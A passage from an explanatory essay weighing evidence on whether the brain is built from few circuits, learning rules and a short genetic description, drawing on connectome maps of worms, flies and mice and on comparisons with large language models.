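These experiments are strong evidence that incoming signals shape what an area of cortex does. They are weaker evidence that all cortex is alike, because the rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones and their auditory cortex kept some of its original wiring. The experiments also compared only two senses, so they cannot show whether the same tissue could learn to plan or use language.

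Some behaviour needs hardly any learning. Zador describes two closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups grow up to dig like their biological parents. But his example of monkeys that prefer faces the first time they see any now looks less secure. In 2017 a Harvard laboratory found that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex, and looked more at hands.

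Both results could be true of the same brain if the specialised mechanisms are mostly outside the cortex. A 2023 census of the mouse brain identified more than 5,000 cell types, with much of the variety in evolutionarily older parts such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Researchers may therefore find fairly uniform tissue when they study perception, but have to work through hundreds of special cases to explain hunger, fear or burrowing.

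### How many learning rules?

The best-known learning rule strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, and long-term potentiation is the main evidence for it. But in 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tracked individual connections in the motor cortex of mice learning a task and found that connections on different branches of the same neuron followed different rules.

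Individual neurons may also be more complicated than most models assume. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed a network five to eight layers deep, whereas a standard artificial neuron is a single unit. *Cellular computation and cognition* describes a more radical criticism by the psychologist Randy Gallistel. He argues that animals remember facts such as distances and amounts, and that stronger or weaker associations cannot store a number. If Gallistel is right, any theory that relies entirely on changing connections between neurons will fail.

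One popular approach to explaining memory would be blocked if the brain could not store facts in the strengths of its synapses. Few neuroscientists accept that it cannot, and engineers have shown that artificial networks can store facts in the strengths of their connections. Needing several learning rules is a smaller problem, because even twenty rules would be a short explanation for changes in 100 trillion synapses.

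### Maps of whole brains

The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of the bird analogy because biologists published a nearly complete map of its nervous system in 1986. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is much the same in every worm. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does, though one from 2024 imitated the way it zigzags towards food.

A map shows where neurons connect but not how strongly, or what effect a signal has when it arrives. In 2023 researchers at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the map, partly because some neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Allen and Greaves were therefore right about this animal. Having so few neurons may even make the worm harder to explain, since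 each one may need to do several jobs.

Research on the fruit fly has given enthusiasts more encouragement. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* presents a complete map of the fly's brain, with roughly 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. Another team used the map to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple equation. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit their targets. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. They tested many such predictions about feeding and grooming in real flies, and about nine in ten were correct.

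The model's results on feeding and grooming are impressive given that it leaves out nearly all the chemistry. But these behaviours are close to reflexes, and the simulated fly never learns or gets hungry. The map of the fly's brain gives mixed evidence on whether the brain is built from repeated parts. The parts for vision contain hundreds of near-identical columns, one for each point in the fly's view, but deeper in the brain, many types of neuron have only one cell on each side.

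In 2025 the American MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the whole brain. The tissue contains around 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, and the team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched films. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect to each other, even after the researchers accounted for the distance between them. Enthusiasts hope to find general rules like this one. However, all the tissue came from the visual areas of one mouse, so it cannot show whether the rest of the cortex follows the same rule.

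A human map of this kind is a long way off. *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates that recording the shapes of all the synapses in one person's cortex would take thousands of terabytes of storage.

### What artificial networks show about brains

Large language models are simple in all three ways. GPT-3 consists of one type of block stacked 96 times. A single rule adjusts its 175 billion connection strengths, changing each one slightly to reduce the error in predicting the next word. A few hundred lines of code can describe a small model of the same kind and how to train it.

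The success of such models weakens the pessimistic argument that language and reasoning are too varied to come from a simple design. It also refutes Allen and Greaves's premise that advanced software would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Engineers took the third of their routes while most of the brain remained unexplained.

Zador made a similar mistake from the opposite direction. He hoped neuroscience would speed up AI, and argued in 2019 that human-like intelligence is so specialised that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". He also thought artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Artificial networks now far exceed a four-year-old in both, although they only loosely resemble a brain.

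The success of artificial neural networks is weak evidence that the brain is simple, because two machines can do the same job in different ways. The rule that trains these networks sends a precise error signal back to every connection, and nobody has shown that the brain does this. The networks also need far more examples. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion words and parts of words, while a ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Zador argues that children need fewer because they start with useful wiring that evolution has already found.

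Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could supply such a head start. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while training a smaller network to generate its 600,000 connection strengths. The smaller network had about 2,000 numbers, 322 times fewer. The network it generated recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 98% for one fully trained in the normal way and 10% for guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, it still recognised 79%.

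So a short description can produce a network that works from the start. But the compression was a thousandfold, far short of the 600,000-fold that a human genome would need. The head start also didn't carry over to pictures of clothes, which the network learned slightly more slowly than one with random connections, as if it first had to forget the digits.

Artificial networks also show that a system with a simple design can be very hard to explain. Engineers know every connection in a language model and the exact rule that set it, and they can repeat any experiment on it. They still cannot fully explain how it produces a particular answer. If the brain turned out to be equally simple in all three ways, neuroscientists would face a similar problem with less access to the system they study, and the simplicity would help people who want to build something like a brain more than people who want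 to understand it.

### Findings that would change each side's mind

Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory for 25 years, was unusual among enthusiasts in saying what would prove him wrong. His undated essay *Why I am Optimistic* argues that thinking reuses the brain's machinery for sight, language and movement. He expected researchers to discover how natural intelligence computes within ten years or so. He thought progress would be either rapid or nonexistent, and promised to give up his theory if five to ten years brought nothing substantial. Few people on either side have made such a promise, but each kind of simplicity suggests a test.

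| Claim | Would support enthusiasts | Would support pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| A few repeated circuits | Detailed maps of areas for sight, movement and planning fit one template with small changes | Each area needs a template of its own |
| A few learning rules | Rules found in one task predict how connections change in a new one | Each new task or brain area reveals another rule |
| A short description | A simulated embryo grows realistic wiring from a small set of genes | The simulation works only after researchers add the wiring of each area by hand |

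The worm offers the earliest test, because it is small enough that researchers could measure the strength of every connection and every chemical signal. If a simulation using those measurements still could not predict how a worm behaves in a new situation, enthusiasts would have to explain why a much larger brain should be easier. If the simulation succeeded, the complexity brake argument would have failed in the case that had seemed to support it most.

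Optimists and pessimists would need to agree beforehand on what counts as simple, because people tend to trust the evidence that suits them. The fly's 100,000 neurons, for example, fall into more than 8,000 types. An optimist can call that a twelvefold simplification, while a pessimist can object that it leaves 8,000 separate things to explain.
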